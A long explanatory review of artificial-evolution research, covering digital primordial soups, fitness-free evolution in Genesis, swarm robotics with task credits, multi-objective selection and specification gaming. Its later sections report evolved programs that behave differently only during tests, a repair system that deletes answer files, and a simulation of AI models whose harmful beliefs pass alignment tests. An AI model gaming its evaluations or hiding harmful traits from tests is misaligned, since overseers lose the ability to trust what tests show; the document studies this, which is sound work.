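*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, July 2026) tests the argument about stepping stones in a system where programs must also copy themselves. The experiment began with 524,288 random programs, each 32 bytes long, with no hand-written ancestor and no built-in copy command. When two programs interact, the system joins their code, runs it for up to 512 instructions and cuts the result in half. A program reproduces if the joined code happens to copy it over the other program.

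Each program also had the task of computing a polynomial such as n² + n on a processor with no multiplication instruction. Before each pair of programs interacted, the system tested the first one on three random inputs. If it was correct, the chance that it could go ahead was 100%, minus a small deduction for slow code. If it was incorrect, the chance was 30%. Solving the task did not copy the program, so programs that could copy themselves soon overwrote any that could only compute.

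Adding tasks as a criterion alongside survival changed how programs reproduced. The first successful replicators needed all 32 bytes to copy themselves, so they had no room for arithmetic, and the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. Later replicators used an instruction that copies a whole block of memory, which took only a few bytes. They took over sooner with tasks, but still did so when the researchers removed the tasks, partly because they withstood mutation better. When the researchers disabled the block-copying instructions, programs evolved a loop that copied one byte at a time. Programs with this loop consistently displaced the older type when there were tasks, but without tasks the change was still incomplete after ten million rounds.

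For the main comparison, the researchers divided the population into 32 niches of 16,384 programs, and each niche had its own polynomial. Programs usually interacted with their neighbours, but 5% of the time the partner came from anywhere in the population. The researchers then gave all 524,288 programs the same task, and repeated this for each of the 32 tasks.

The single-task populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, although each task had 32 times as many programs working on it. Partial credit for near misses made no significant difference. The linked niches did far better, but niches with no contact solved nothing harder than first-order polynomials such as 2n. Too much contact was also harmful, and the niches solved fewer of the harder tasks when half of all partners came from the whole population.

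Links helped because programs that had solved an easy polynomial could spread into a niche with a harder one and evolve there. The researchers traced how programs had spread between niches and turned the most common path into a sequence of tasks for the whole population: 2n, then n² + n, then 2n² + n, and on to cubics. This worked markedly better on the quadratic and cubic tasks than the sequence a person might try first, which starts n, n², n³.

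Cicala and colleagues present the failure of the single-task populations as an example of Lehman and Stanley's point about objectives, and it is a good example. Computing a hard polynomial takes several pieces of code that don't help with that task until all of them are present, so rewarding that task alone does little to favor programs that have only some of the pieces.

The successful population had 32 objectives, so the result does not support having none. The population that followed the retraced sequence also had objectives, given one at a time in a helpful order. The experiment counts slightly against leaving reproduction to the organisms. When the researchers built copying into the system, so that programs could devote all their code to arithmetic, the population solved more of the hard tasks. The linked niches may also owe some of their success to how similar the tasks were. A program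 that computes n² + n already does much of the computation needed for 2n² + n, and unrelated tasks might not build on one another in this way.

### Genesis: taking the score away

The arguments so far have been about how goals can get in the way. In *Evolving Self-Organising Agents Without Fitness*, Sharma (2026) used a platform called Genesis to test a separate question, whether evolution keeps going when a designer removes the goal. In Genesis, 512 agents live on a grid of 128 by 128 cells where two simulated chemicals react and spread. An agent senses the chemicals around it and its own energy, and it can move, secrete or do nothing. Its genome is a string of codes that can grow or shrink.

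A genome's running cost rises with its length, L. The main part of this cost is 0.005 × L^1.5, so doubling the length multiplies that part by about 2.8. The system rejects any offspring whose cost is above the current limit, whatever else the offspring can do.

An earlier version of Genesis scored agents on how fast they gained energy. Sharma reduced the weight of this score to zero over 2,000 generations and let each run continue to generation 10,000. Seven of the twelve runs stayed active, but with so few runs, the 95% interval for the true rate is wide, from about 30% to 83%. Sharma measured activity by the share of genetic changes that lasted more than 500 generations, and a change can last that long without being useful.

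Sharma found that runs failed in three ways. In "metabolic overload", genomes came to need more resources than the agents could sustain. In "dominance monopolisation", one lineage crowded out the others, which left little variety for selection to act on. In "neutral drift saturation", genomes kept changing without affecting how the agents fared. Metabolic overload resembles what happened to the Tierra communities that died out after their genomes grew, though copying errors probably caused those extinctions.

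In all seven successful runs, the measured complexity of the agents' behaviour levelled off between 140 and 155. Sharma based this measure on how well a standard compression program could shorten a record of the agents' actions. She takes the agreement between runs as confirmation that the ceiling is structural and not an accident of implementation. The agreement does make chance an unlikely explanation, but all the runs used the same world, type of genome and measure, and a limit in any of these would also appear in every run.

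Her next experiment tried to raise the limit on complexity by letting agents change their surroundings with a chemical that others could sense. In half of the twenty runs, agents spent the energy to secrete the chemical but the system released none, so any difference between the halves had to come from the chemical itself. The halves did not differ, and complexity did not grow in either over 50,000 generations. The experiment was well designed, and its result counts against the idea that letting organisms affect one another is enough to keep evolution producing new traits.

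Sharma then changed the genome so that it describes a small network that generates the weights of the agent's controller, and mutations can add to this network. Another new rule protects agents with unusual networks from immediate competition with established types. In four runs of 5,000 generations, genome size and the number of species began to differ between the real condition and a sham one, which Sharma calls preliminary evidence that complexity can grow again. In a later version, the network grew from about 52 nodes to 467, while a run capped at 52 nodes stagnated by generation 1,200.

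This fits the idea that the old genome caused the ceiling, but the evidence is weak. The tests on the later version all used one random seed. The new genome and the protection rule were also introduced together, so the results can't show which of them mattered. The protection rule is odd in a system without fitness because it works by "fitness sharing", which normally means dividing an agent's score among similar agents. Sharma does not say what replaces the score.

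### Are the constraints goals by another name?

Two other mechanisms kept Genesis running. One adjusts how strict the limits are so that between 70% and 90% of the population stays viable:

λ(t+1) = λ(t) + 0.01 × (target − V(t))

where V(t) is the viable share at time t. If the target is 80% and only 60% are viable, λ rises by 0.002 in that step. (Sharma calls λ the intensity of the constraints, but the formula makes sense only if a higher λ means looser limits. Otherwise it would tighten them on a population that was already dying.) The other mechanism keeps an archive of varied genotypes. It removes lineages that become too dominant, and it puts archived genotypes back into the population when novelty falls below a threshold.

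Sharma argues that neither mechanism is a hidden fitness function, since the first encodes no preference about which behaviour survives. This is mostly right for the first mechanism, which works like a thermostat, making survival easier or harder for all agents at once. It does affect how strongly selection acts on long genomes, because the limit it adjusts applies to the resources they use, but it does not rank one agent above another.

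The archive, by contrast, measures novelty much as Lehman and Stanley do, by distance from the nearest neighbours in a space of behaviours. It removes lineages that are too common, which is survivor selection, and brings back genotypes that are unlike the rest, which is close to parent selection. Both decisions depend on a quantity that the program computes and that is not part of the agents' world, so the archive adds novelty as a selection criterion.

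The limit on running costs is a borderline case. Sharma points out that the system does not minimise the cost and treats two genomes alike if both are under the limit. The limit is therefore much weaker than a score that rewards every small saving. Still, the designer's program computes a number for each offspring and discards those over the limit, which amounts to a score with only two values.

There may be more criteria than these. Outside the paper, Sharma describes selection without the score as "Pareto-based", comparing agents on survivability, efficient use of resources and stable interactions. In such a comparison, one agent beats another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. This is multi-objective selection, so if the system works this way, Sharma removed the single overall score but left several separate criteria in place.

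The runs without these mechanisms are the closest thing in Genesis to a test of survival alone. Without either one of the two, the failure rate rose from about 42% to over 90%, so Genesis gives little support to the claim that evolution can do without outside criteria. Tierra and the grid world of Bejjani and colleagues are better evidence that survival-only populations can last and adapt, since neither had an archive or a thermostat. In both Genesis and Tierra, it was hard to keep new complexity appearing after the early discoveries.

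### Is the choice of world a choice of goal?

If Genesis has criteria in its rules, perhaps every simulated world does, since somebody always designs the world. The advocates accept much of this. Ray wrote that Tierra's operating system and instruction set determine which relationships between programs are possible. Channon and Damper admit that specifying Geb's five actions limits evolution to behaviour built from them.

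Pichler and Cañamero's ecosystem has no global fitness score, but it still has a criterion set by its designers. Agents gather energy, and each agent's neural network sets how much of it to move into a separate store for reproduction. When the store reaches a threshold, the agent reproduces. Agents therefore control when they breed and how much energy they put into it. But they can't build their own offspring, so the researchers had to write the rule that does this, and describe it as a fitness criterion. The program also adds random agents whenever the population falls below a minimum.

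Ray replies that the key question is what does the copying. Tierra's programs copy themselves, so the designer decides what they can do but not which behaviors will succeed, much as the inventors of chess set how the pieces move without choosing the best openings.

How well this reply works depends on the world. It works well for Tierra, where the moves combine in ways that Ray did not foresee, but it fails for Shkolnikov's Petri dish, where controllers lasted longer near food. Nothing there computed a score, but being near food was the only way to last longer, and the designer had chosen it. A score for time spent near food would have selected for much the same behaviour.

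Taylor's answer is to move the designer's decisions to a lower level. In Tierra, only a program's instructions exist in the shared memory. The system gives every newborn program its registers and processor, so programs can never evolve a different kind of processor. Taylor proposes what he calls full embodiment, in which organisms consist entirely of parts that obey the world's general laws. Organisms would then have to build every part of their offspring themselves, and every part could evolve. He would also have the world conserve matter, so that organisms become food for one another and the success of each depends on the others.

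None of the systems Taylor reviews meets both conditions. Von Neumann's self-copying machines were fully embodied, but they did not need to collect materials, and small disturbances easily broke them. Even a world that met both conditions would need a designer to write its physics, and Taylor accepts that the physics would limit which organisms could exist. The designer would have much less idea which of them the physics would favour. This is useful to a researcher who hopes for surprises, but a serious drawback for anyone who needs the agents to do a particular job.

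## What happens when a second criterion is added to survival?

Survival-only selection produces agents that survive and spread their genomes, and anything else they do is a side effect. If someone releases a swarm of mEDEA robots to clear scrap from a field, the robots will evolve to keep moving and to meet one another, but they will pick up scrap only when it is in their way.

*Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) describes the problem as combining viability with usefulness. A robot has to keep its battery charged and avoid getting stuck, but also do the job its owner wants. Scoring robots on the job alone can fail too, because they may work until their batteries run out or stay at the work site, where no other robot can receive their genomes. Even an excellent controller then leaves no successors.

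How much survival a designer gives up for usefulness depends on whether the agents that survive well also tend to be useful, and on how the algorithm combines the two criteria.

### Four ways to combine criteria

Imagine three robots that collect small discs called pucks. Each robot also tries to spread its genome to ten receivers.

| Robot | Receivers reached, out of 10 | Pucks collected |
|---|---|---|
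| Roamer | 10 | 1 |
| Balancer | 6 | 4 |
| Worker | 2 | 9 |

A weighted sum turns the two numbers into one:

score = w × receivers + (1 − w) × pucks

With w = 0.6, Roamer wins with 6.4, ahead of Balancer's 5.2 and Worker's 4.8. With w = 0.4, Worker wins with 6.2. At w = 0.5, Roamer and Worker tie at 5.5 and Balancer has 5. No weight puts Balancer first, because a group that is half Roamers and half Workers averages 6 receivers and 5 pucks per robot, against Balancer's 6 and 4. The designer might still prefer Balancer, for example if every robot has to be able to do both. Trianni and López-Ibáñez (2015), in *Advantages of Task-Specific Multi-Objective Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics*, acknowledge this limitation of weighted sums but think it may matter little in robotics, where the best available compromises are often better than such a mixture.

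A Pareto comparison needs no weights, and it keeps all three robots because each beats the others on something. If Balancer had a mutant child that reached five receivers and collected four pucks, the program would discard the child, because Balancer beats it on one criterion and ties on the other. The method keeps Balancer, but also Roamer, which hardly works at all.

A third method sets a minimum and ignores differences above it. If a robot must reach at least five receivers, Worker fails, while Roamer and Balancer pass and have equal chances of leaving copies. Roamer's descendants can then lose half their range without reducing their chances, and any other trait can vary freely. Adding a minimum of three pucks would leave only Balancer. But if the designer imposed that minimum on the first generation of random controllers, all of them might fail. Sharma's Genesis sets a minimum standard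 of this kind by limiting running costs. Plain mEDEA is similar, since a robot needs only one received genome to stay active, but genomes that reach more robots still leave more successors.

The fourth method uses separate stages for survival and the task. The world determines which receivers each genome reaches, and each receiver then chooses among the genomes it has. The table compares receivers that choose at random with receivers that choose the genome with the most pucks, assuming that chance decides which receivers Balancer and Worker reach:

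| Robot | Expected successors, random choice | Expected successors, choice by pucks |
|---|---|---|
| Roamer | 6.4 | 3.2 |
| Balancer | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Worker | 0.8 | 2.0 |

Worker wins at every receiver it reaches, but it reaches only two. Balancer does best overall because it usually beats Roamer and reaches many more receivers than Worker. A robot that reached no receivers would leave no successors, however many pucks it collected.

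### MONEE: survival first, then the task

MONEE (short for "multi-objective and open-ended evolution") uses separate stages. Haasdijk and colleagues built it on mEDEA but changed when robots receive genomes:

1. For about 2,000 time steps, a robot moves as its controller dictates. It earns a credit for each puck it drives over and keeps a separate count for each task.
2. Whenever it comes within range of a robot that is standing still as an "egg", it transmits its genome and its credit counts so far.
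3. At the end of its lifetime, the robot becomes an egg. It stands still for 200 steps and stores the genomes and credits that it receives.
4. It ranks those genomes by their credits and picks one, with better chances for higher ranks.
5. It mutates the chosen genome and begins a new life with it.

A parent loses nothing by passing on its credits, because the egg receives only a copy of the count.

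Haasdijk and colleagues call the environment's role "survivor selection" and the choice among genomes in an egg "parent selection." The term "survivor selection" fits loosely, because every genome's lifetime ends at a set time. The environment determines how many eggs a genome reaches, and the credits determine which genome in an egg gets a successor.

Each of the 64 runs simulated 100 robots for a million time steps. The arena was about 330 robot lengths across and held 150 green pucks and 150 red ones. When a robot collected a puck, another appeared at a random place. Collecting each colour was a separate task with its own sensors, so robots had to evolve the ability to find each colour separately. In the control runs, eggs picked genomes at random, as in mEDEA.

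MONEE's robots collected few pucks for the first 100,000 steps. After that, the number rose quickly and was still rising at the end. The control robots collected far fewer, and only by running into pucks. Genome transfers levelled off at about 40 per 1,000 steps in both cases, after rising slightly faster under MONEE. By this measure, MONEE's robots got better at collecting pucks without getting worse at spreading their genomes.

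Haasdijk and colleagues also tracked which behaviour went with having offspring. Distance travelled mattered first, and pucks began to matter soon after. From about 200,000 steps, pucks mattered more than distance, probably because almost every robot travelled far by then. Selection for pucks also appeared much stronger when robots had shorter lives. The researchers suggest that shorter lives make robots that seek out pucks stand out more from those that merely bump into them.

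Their measure probably exaggerates this last effect. They used the p-value of a statistical test on all the robots that finished a lifetime within a fixed interval, and p-values shrink as the number of cases grows. When lives are shorter, more robots finish one within each interval, so the p-value would fall even if pucks mattered no more than before.

### An exchange rate between tasks

To compare red credits with green ones, an egg sets an exchange rate based on the genomes it has received, so that credits for a task are worth more when they are rarer. For example, if its genomes carry 40 green credits and 10 red ones in total, a red credit is worth four green ones. A genome with 12 green credits then scores 12, while one with 4 green and 3 red scores 4 + (3 × 4) = 16. Without the exchange rate, the first genome would have won by 12 to 7.

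When robots could collect both colours without a penalty, the exchange rate made no significant difference. Populations collected roughly equal numbers of each colour with or without it.

The exchange rate became necessary when Haasdijk and colleagues made generalists slower. A robot that had collected only one colour moved at full speed, and one that had collected equal numbers of both moved at half speed. Most populations then collected one colour almost exclusively if there was no exchange rate. The exchange rate kept populations collecting both, because individual robots remained generalists despite the lost speed. When the researchers increased the pressure to specialise much further, they hoped for a balance of red specialists and green specialists, but most populations settled on one colour even with the exchange rate.

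The exchange rate also made populations fairly insensitive to how many credits each task earned. When a green puck earned 100 times as many credits as a red one, robots collected somewhat more green pucks but still put considerable effort into red ones. Most of the difference cancels out because awarding 100 credits for each green puck also makes green credits 100 times as common. This protects a designer who sets the credit values carelessly, but it also means that a designer who values green pucks 100 times as highly can't convey that by awarding more credits for them.

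### When the task shortens life

Haasdijk and colleagues acknowledge that survival and the task did not conflict in their experiment. Robots had to travel to find eggs, and travelling also brought them to pucks. The experiment therefore shows that selection for a task can do almost no harm to survival when the same behaviour serves both criteria.

In *Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics*, Haasdijk (2015) set survival against collecting pucks by making the pucks poisonous. Each puck cut a robot's remaining lifetime by 0, 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50%, depending on the experiment. At 50%, a robot that found a puck every 200 steps would die after 675 steps instead of 2,000 and collect three pucks instead of nine or ten. Only one colour counted this time. To choose a parent, an egg compared two of its genomes and took the one whose robot had collected more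 pucks. Haasdijk ran each version 32 times.

When pucks were poisonous, robots still evolved to collect them, even though this shortened their lives. At poison levels up to 20%, they collected pucks at about the same rate per step of active life as when pucks were harmless. At 50%, the rate fell clearly but not dramatically. The total number of pucks collected fell too, partly because robots with shorter lives spent more of their time as eggs. Even so, robots at the 50% level collected many more pucks than the control robots did when pucks were harmless. The control robots, whose eggs ignored pucks when choosing, evolved to avoid the poisonous ones.

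This result surprised Haasdijk, because a robot that dies early reaches fewer eggs. The selection method explains much of it. If an egg holds five genomes and two are drawn at random for comparison, the best collector has a 40% chance of becoming the parent, and the worst has none. A robot that avoids pucks may live its full lifetime and reach twice as many eggs, but it will leave few successors if most of those eggs also hold a collector's genome.

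Haasdijk then measured how closely behaviour correlated with number of offspring. In the control runs, the correlation for distance travelled was only about 0.1. In the runs with a task, the correlation for pucks was clearly higher than 0.1 when poison levels were 20% or less, and slightly higher at 50%. Haasdijk concludes that even a small difference between two selection pressures can let one outweigh the other.

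*An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms* cites this experiment as showing that strong selection for a task can outweigh any selection by the environment. That claim is too broad, because the two pressures were already close at the 50% level. Death also did not remove robots from the swarm. A robot whose lifetime ran out stood still for 200 steps and then started again with a new genome. If early death had destroyed robots, the same preference for collectors could have shrunk the swarm, and the selection rule would not have prevented it.

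The experiment shows that survival need not take priority just because it is tested first. These robots evolved to shorten their lives by collecting pucks that were of no use to them, because collecting pucks made their genomes more likely to be selected.

### Scoring survival itself

The weak selection in Haasdijk's control runs suggests that a designer who cares about robust robots might want to strengthen it. The relative energy score that Hart and colleagues added to mEDEA was meant to do this. It measures a robot's energy balance, δ, against those of the robots within range:

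relative fitness = (δ − local average of δ) / local standard deviation of δ

If a robot has gained 300 units, and the local average is 100 with a standard deviation of 100, it scores 2.

In some runs, robots considered this score when choosing among the genomes they had received. In others, robots chose at random as before, but the score determined how often or how far each robot broadcast. Robots scoring at or below the local average did not broadcast, and those scoring two standard deviations above it broadcast at full strength.

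Each experiment used 100 robots and 30 runs of 500 generations. Both ways of adjusting the broadcasts left swarms with significantly more energy and more active robots than plain mEDEA. Random adjustments did not, so the benefit came from the link to energy. Of the ways to choose genomes, always taking the highest scorer worked best. Picking genomes with chances proportional to their scores also helped, but comparing two genomes and taking the better one made no significant difference.

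Haasdijk's eggs used the same two-way comparison, where it outweighed a large loss of lifetime. The difference may arise because relative scores are harder to compare. A robot that scores 1 among starving neighbours may have less energy than one that scores 0 among well-fed neighbours, whereas a count of pucks means the same thing everywhere.

Adjusting the broadcasts also meant sending fewer genomes or sending them over shorter distances, which would save energy on real robots. The experiment didn't count this saving because broadcasting used no energy in the simulation. In *A Closer Look at Adaptation Mechanisms in Simulated Environment-Driven Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, Steyven (2017) later added the energy used for communication to the simulator.

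These results count against the view that leaving selection to the environment is the best way to get robust agents. Hart and colleagues were aiming only for survival, and adding a score still improved it. Plain mEDEA makes poor use of the available information, because a robot that has received genomes from both a thriving neighbour and a failing one is equally likely to pick either.

### When several objectives beat one

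Trianni and López-Ibáñez compared selection by a single score with selection by Pareto comparisons in three robot problems, with 20 runs for each method. The experiments show when a second criterion helps, though not what adding one to survival does, because a program scored the robots in all three problems.

The first problem was to drive around a looping maze. The traditional score multiplies a reward for moving fast and straight by a reward for keeping away from walls. Robots selected on this score evolved to turn in the same direction at every obstacle. This was quick and scored well, but the maze has both left and right turns, so the robots got trapped and visited less than a fifth of it.

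Selecting on the two rewards separately produced a wider range of robots. Some drove fast without avoiding obstacles and others kept clear of walls without going anywhere, but many followed a wall and explored the maze well. Weighted sums produced good explorers only occasionally, even when the researchers tried five different weights.

Neither reward measured exploration, so Pareto selection did not favor wall-following over other good compromises. A person had to pick out the wall-followers afterwards. Engineers can do this because they inspect the results before using them, but no one is there to make that choice when a swarm evolves unattended.

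The second problem was to get ten robots to move as a group. The objectives were how far the group travelled and how close together it stayed. The robots started near one another, so a group that stood still already scored well on closeness. Many runs with weighted sums got stuck at this solution, some even with 80% of the weight on movement. Pareto selection can keep a group that moves but scatters, and its descendants may then evolve to stay together. Pareto selection produced reasonably good compromises in every run.

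The third problem is the clearest example of when a second objective is worth adding. Six robots had to switch off 18 beacons, and a beacon switched off only when enough robots were close to it at the same time. When two robots were enough, single-score evolution usually found a solution by luck and then improved it, so the second objective made little difference to performance. When a beacon needed three robots, most single-score runs stayed near zero because random controllers almost never brought three robots together. Adding an objective for visiting many beacons let selection favour some controllers over others from the start, and every run then produced good solutions.

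A single score can work better than several objectives when it guides the search well. In the maze, the traditional method reached the highest values of its own score more often than Pareto selection did, because it did not also search for other compromises. Trianni and López-Ibáñez therefore recommend several objectives when the designer knows little about the problem beforehand, and they consider good single scores rare in robotics.

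They also warn against adding objectives without limit. If two agents differ at random on k independent criteria, the chance that one of them beats the other on all k is

2 × (1/2)ᵏ

If the criteria are independent, the chance that one of two random agents beats the other on every criterion is one half for two criteria, but only 1 in 512 for ten. With ten criteria, almost every agent is better than any given rival at something, so a Pareto comparison discards very few agents and selection becomes much weaker.

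### A cost on connections

An added criterion can apply to the structure of a network rather than to a task. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested what happens when evolving networks also have to keep their connections few and short. Biologists have long wondered why animal brains and other natural networks are modular, or made up of densely connected clusters with few links between them. Modular networks may adapt more easily, but that benefit comes later, and selection acts on agents' current performance.

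The networks received input from an artificial retina of eight pixels and had to answer whether a certain kind of pattern appeared on both the left and the right side. One set of populations evolved for correct answers alone. In the other, selection also favored networks with a lower connection cost, which is the sum of the squared lengths of their connections. To keep performance more important, the program considered this cost only 25% of the time, a simple way to give criteria different importance in a Pareto comparison without adding them together.

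Each method had 50 runs of 25,000 generations. The researchers also took networks that had solved the problem perfectly and changed the question from whether both sides had a pattern to whether either side did, or the reverse.

| Median result, except where noted | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Correct answers | 98% | 100% |
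| Runs that put left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

Links between the two halves of the retina add to the connection penalty, so the penalty favours networks that process each half separately and combine the answers at the end. When the question changes, such a network can keep the parts that process each half and alter only the last step. The penalty probably also helped evolution find perfect networks in the first place, because networks with fewer connections have fewer numbers to adjust.

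Clune and colleagues ruled out two simpler explanations. A second objective that gave each network a random number did not have the same effect, so adding just any second criterion was not enough. Networks also did not become modular when mutations removed connections ten times as often as they added them. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues later found in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* (2016) that a connection cost also leads to hierarchical networks, with modules built from smaller modules.

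The faster adaptation depended on the new question having the same two parts as the old one. Modular networks might have had no advantage if the change had required the network to combine pixels from both sides in a new way. The program in this experiment scored both criteria, but in a survival-only world, a designer could create a similar pressure by making each connection use energy, as nerve cells do in animals.

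### Keeping different kinds of agent

Selection tends to reduce variety, which is a problem if the designer doesn't yet know which abilities will be useful. Novelty search deals with this by rewarding agents for behaving in new ways. Google DeepMind's Habitats instead keeps agents that are the best at something, and what they are best at also evolves.

Bolouri, Mehenni and Toyama (2026), in *Habitats*, describe a population in which each individual has a reward function, which a language model writes as a short program, and a policy, a controller that has learned from that reward. Each generation, the system tests every policy on every reward function. An individual survives only if its policy is the best in the population at its own reward and does better there than random behaviour.

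Roamer, Balancer and Worker could all survive under this rule. Suppose Roamer's reward counts receivers, Worker's counts pucks, and Balancer's multiplies the two counts. Each robot then scores highest on its own reward. On Balancer's reward, for example, Balancer scores 24, Worker 18 and Roamer 10. A newcomer that reached seven receivers and collected ten pucks would eliminate Worker and Balancer, but not Roamer.

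In one run, in a simple world where agents arrange playing cards, a policy that had learned to solve an arithmetic puzzle did better at several other objectives than the policies trained for them. It replaced those policies, which left the population with a narrower range of behaviours. New objectives later restored the variety.

Two language-model roles produced these new objectives. A Planner uses the test results and a measure of how much the policies differ to decide which reward functions to change and how. A Mutator then writes the code. In four simulated environments with three runs each, diversity in the final generation averaged 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. It averaged 0.22 without the Planner and 0.16 when the model wrote new rewards without building on the survivors.

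All three versions used the same survival rule, so these figures measure the benefit of the Planner, not the contribution of the rule itself. The Planner's instructions also call for more exploration when diversity is low. This makes diversity another added criterion, so it is not very surprising that Habitats, whose Planner was trying to raise diversity, scored highest on it.

A test on ten new card tasks, which the researchers had chosen before evolution began, is better evidence that the variety was useful. For each version, they trained a controller to switch between 15 surviving policies. After 10,000 practice episodes, the controller with the Habitats policies won 62% of its comparisons with policies trained from scratch for 20,000 episodes. The controllers for the other two versions won 53% and 47%. The comparison doesn't count the effort of evolving the 15 policies, so Habitats would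 save effort overall only if people reused the policies for enough tasks.

The survival rule does not favor objectives that people would find useful. An individual with a peculiar objective may even be more likely to survive than one with a common objective, because other policies are less likely to be good at it by accident. Bolouri and colleagues warn that a system like theirs could produce unintended goals or exploit flaws in its evaluation if people used it outside controlled simulations, and say a human should approve its objectives before anyone deploys them.

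## Do evolving agents exploit the criteria they are given?

Selection acts on what a program measures, which may differ from what its designer meant. If there is an easier way to a high score than the intended one, mutations will probably find it first. The agents that use it leave the most copies, and later mutations refine it. Economists know this problem as Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people have a reason to raise it. The score goes up as planned but the agents don't do what the designer wanted, whereas with a deceptive objective, following the score fails to produce a high score.

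Lehman and colleagues collected researchers' stories of evolving agents exploiting the criteria they were given, and think this is probably the most common way that digital evolution surprises the people who run it. The collection shows how this happens, but it can't show how often, because they chose 32 stories from 90 submissions.

### Falling instead of walking

In 1994, Karl Sims tried to evolve walking creatures made of simulated blocks. He scored them by their average speed in ten simulated seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid towers that fell over, and some somersaulted as they landed, which carried them further. If a tower 10 metres high topples, its middle travels about 5 metres sideways, which averages 0.5 metres per second over the trial. Growing taller also takes much less coordination than walking. Sims fixed this by letting each creature settle before the scoring began.

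Peter Krcah later bred creatures to jump. He first scored them on the greatest height their centre of gravity reached, and some evolved into tall towers that never moved. He then scored them on how far the block that started lowest got from the ground, and some did nearly ten times better. These had a few large blocks on top of a long pole. They kicked the foot of the pole off the ground and fell head first, which swung the foot high into the air. The new score would have looked like a great success from the numbers alone, but Krcah found the problem by watching the creatures.

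GenProg, a system that repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it, exploited gaps in its tests. In one experiment, the tests checked whether a sorting program's output was in order. The evolved repair always returned an empty list, which has nothing out of order. In another experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in text files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect marks to that program and all its rivals, so selection could no longer favor one over another.

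### Passing a test by behaving differently

Avida is a world of self-copying programs, like Tierra, but its programs can run faster by performing calculation tasks. To study how they cope with high mutation rates, Charles Ofria needed to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he added a criterion. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent.

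The programs' copying rates stayed level at first, then began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment gave every program the same inputs, and that programs had evolved to stop copying in response to them. These programs seemed not to reproduce in the test, so the system did not remove them. In the main world, they copied themselves faster than their parents had.

Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the main world. This helped, but programs evolved that performed the tasks only some of the time. A program that performs them half the time has a 50% chance of looking slow in the test. The system tested only new mutants, so one lucky result could protect all of a program's unmutated descendants.

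He eventually solved the problem by tracking how fast programs reproduced in the main world and removing any that reproduced faster than their ancestors. This worked because programs no longer had a separate test to react to.

The programs only needed to halt on certain inputs, without any idea of a test, just as the robots that hid food only needed to flash less near it. The case shows that removing agents that fail a test can favour agents that behave well only during the test.

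### Loopholes in a world without a score

A survival-only world has no score to exploit, but its rules can still reward something the designer didn't intend. The best-known example is in *Computational Genetics, Physiology, Metabolism, Neural Systems, Learning, Vision, and Behavior or PolyWorld*, where Yaeger describes populations of "indolent cannibals" that hardly moved. They mated with one another, fought, killed one another and ate the dead.

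*Polyworld Movies*, a set of notes on recordings from the simulator, explains the loophole. Parents didn't have to give their offspring any energy, but the system gave every newborn a good supply, so children were an excellent source of food. Suppose a newborn starts with 100 units of energy, and its parents use 30 units between them to mate and kill it. By eating it, they can gain up to 70 units net without gathering any food.

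Yaeger changed the rules so that parents had to give each child some of their own energy, a share set by their genes. Eating a newborn could then yield no more energy than its parents had given it. The behaviour became limited to occasional bursts, mostly near corners, where organisms that moved poorly tended to collect.

Eating their children only partly explains how these agents lived. In another test, Yaeger removed all the food that dead organisms normally left behind, and the same kind of colony still evolved. He concluded that the colony's main benefit was a ready supply of mates. If newborns still received free energy in that test, it may also have helped, since they could have lived on it long enough to mate.

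Polyworld's makeshift fitness function rewarded eating and mating, among other things, so it might also have helped such colonies get started. It played no part once the colonies could sustain themselves.

*Out of Control* describes a long run of Tierra in which programs received processor time in proportion to their length. A program of 36 instructions evolved that calculated its length correctly, then doubled the result by shifting its binary digits one place. It received the processor time due to a program of 72 instructions, and its descendants swept through the population. Ray had not set length as a goal, but the rule for sharing time relied on a measurement of length that programs could inflate.

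In a few later Polyworld runs, the program selected agents by scoring the complexity of their neural networks instead of by survival. According to *Polyworld Movies*, complexity in one of these runs grew to about three times the highest level in some earlier survival-only runs, but the agents never paid much attention to food. Selecting for complexity increased it whether or not it was useful. The comparison is imperfect because this run had moving food and growing barriers, and natural selection hadn't done well under those conditions either.

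### Harmful beliefs that pass the test

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulates what happens when developers repeatedly build new AI models from those that do best on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers want. Each simulated model is a set of beliefs, not a real AI model. Each belief b has a true value, v(b), which is how much good or harm it does in the world, and an alignment signal, a(b), which is how good it looks in a test. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its true value is negative but its signal is positive.

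A test consists of questions, and A(b, q) is how strongly question q activates belief b. A model's score on a question is the average signal of its beliefs, weighted by how strongly the question activates them:

F_q(m) = Σ A(b, q) × a(b) / Σ A(b, q)

Both sums run over the beliefs of model m. The model's fitness, F(m), is its average score on the questions that activate at least one of its beliefs. Its true value, U(m), is the sum of v(b) over all its beliefs, including any that no question activates.

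For example, take a model with three beliefs:

| Belief | Signal | True value |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| C | −0.2 | 0.4 |

The model scores 0.7 on a question that activates A and B equally, and 0.5 on a second question that activates only B. Its fitness on the two questions is therefore 0.6, although its true value is −0.3.

The chance that the program copies a model is proportional to e^(βF), where F is the model's fitness and β is the strength of selection. A model with a fitness of 0.6 is about 1.1 times as likely to be copied as one with 0.5 when β is 1, and about 4.5 times as likely when β is 15.

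In the simplest version, children are exact copies of their parents, so the population loses variety until a few sets of beliefs, or just one, remain. A harmful belief can become universal if it belongs to a set that wins. How often this happens depends mainly on ρ, the correlation between signal and true value. Before selection, the expected share of deceptive beliefs is

1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / 2π

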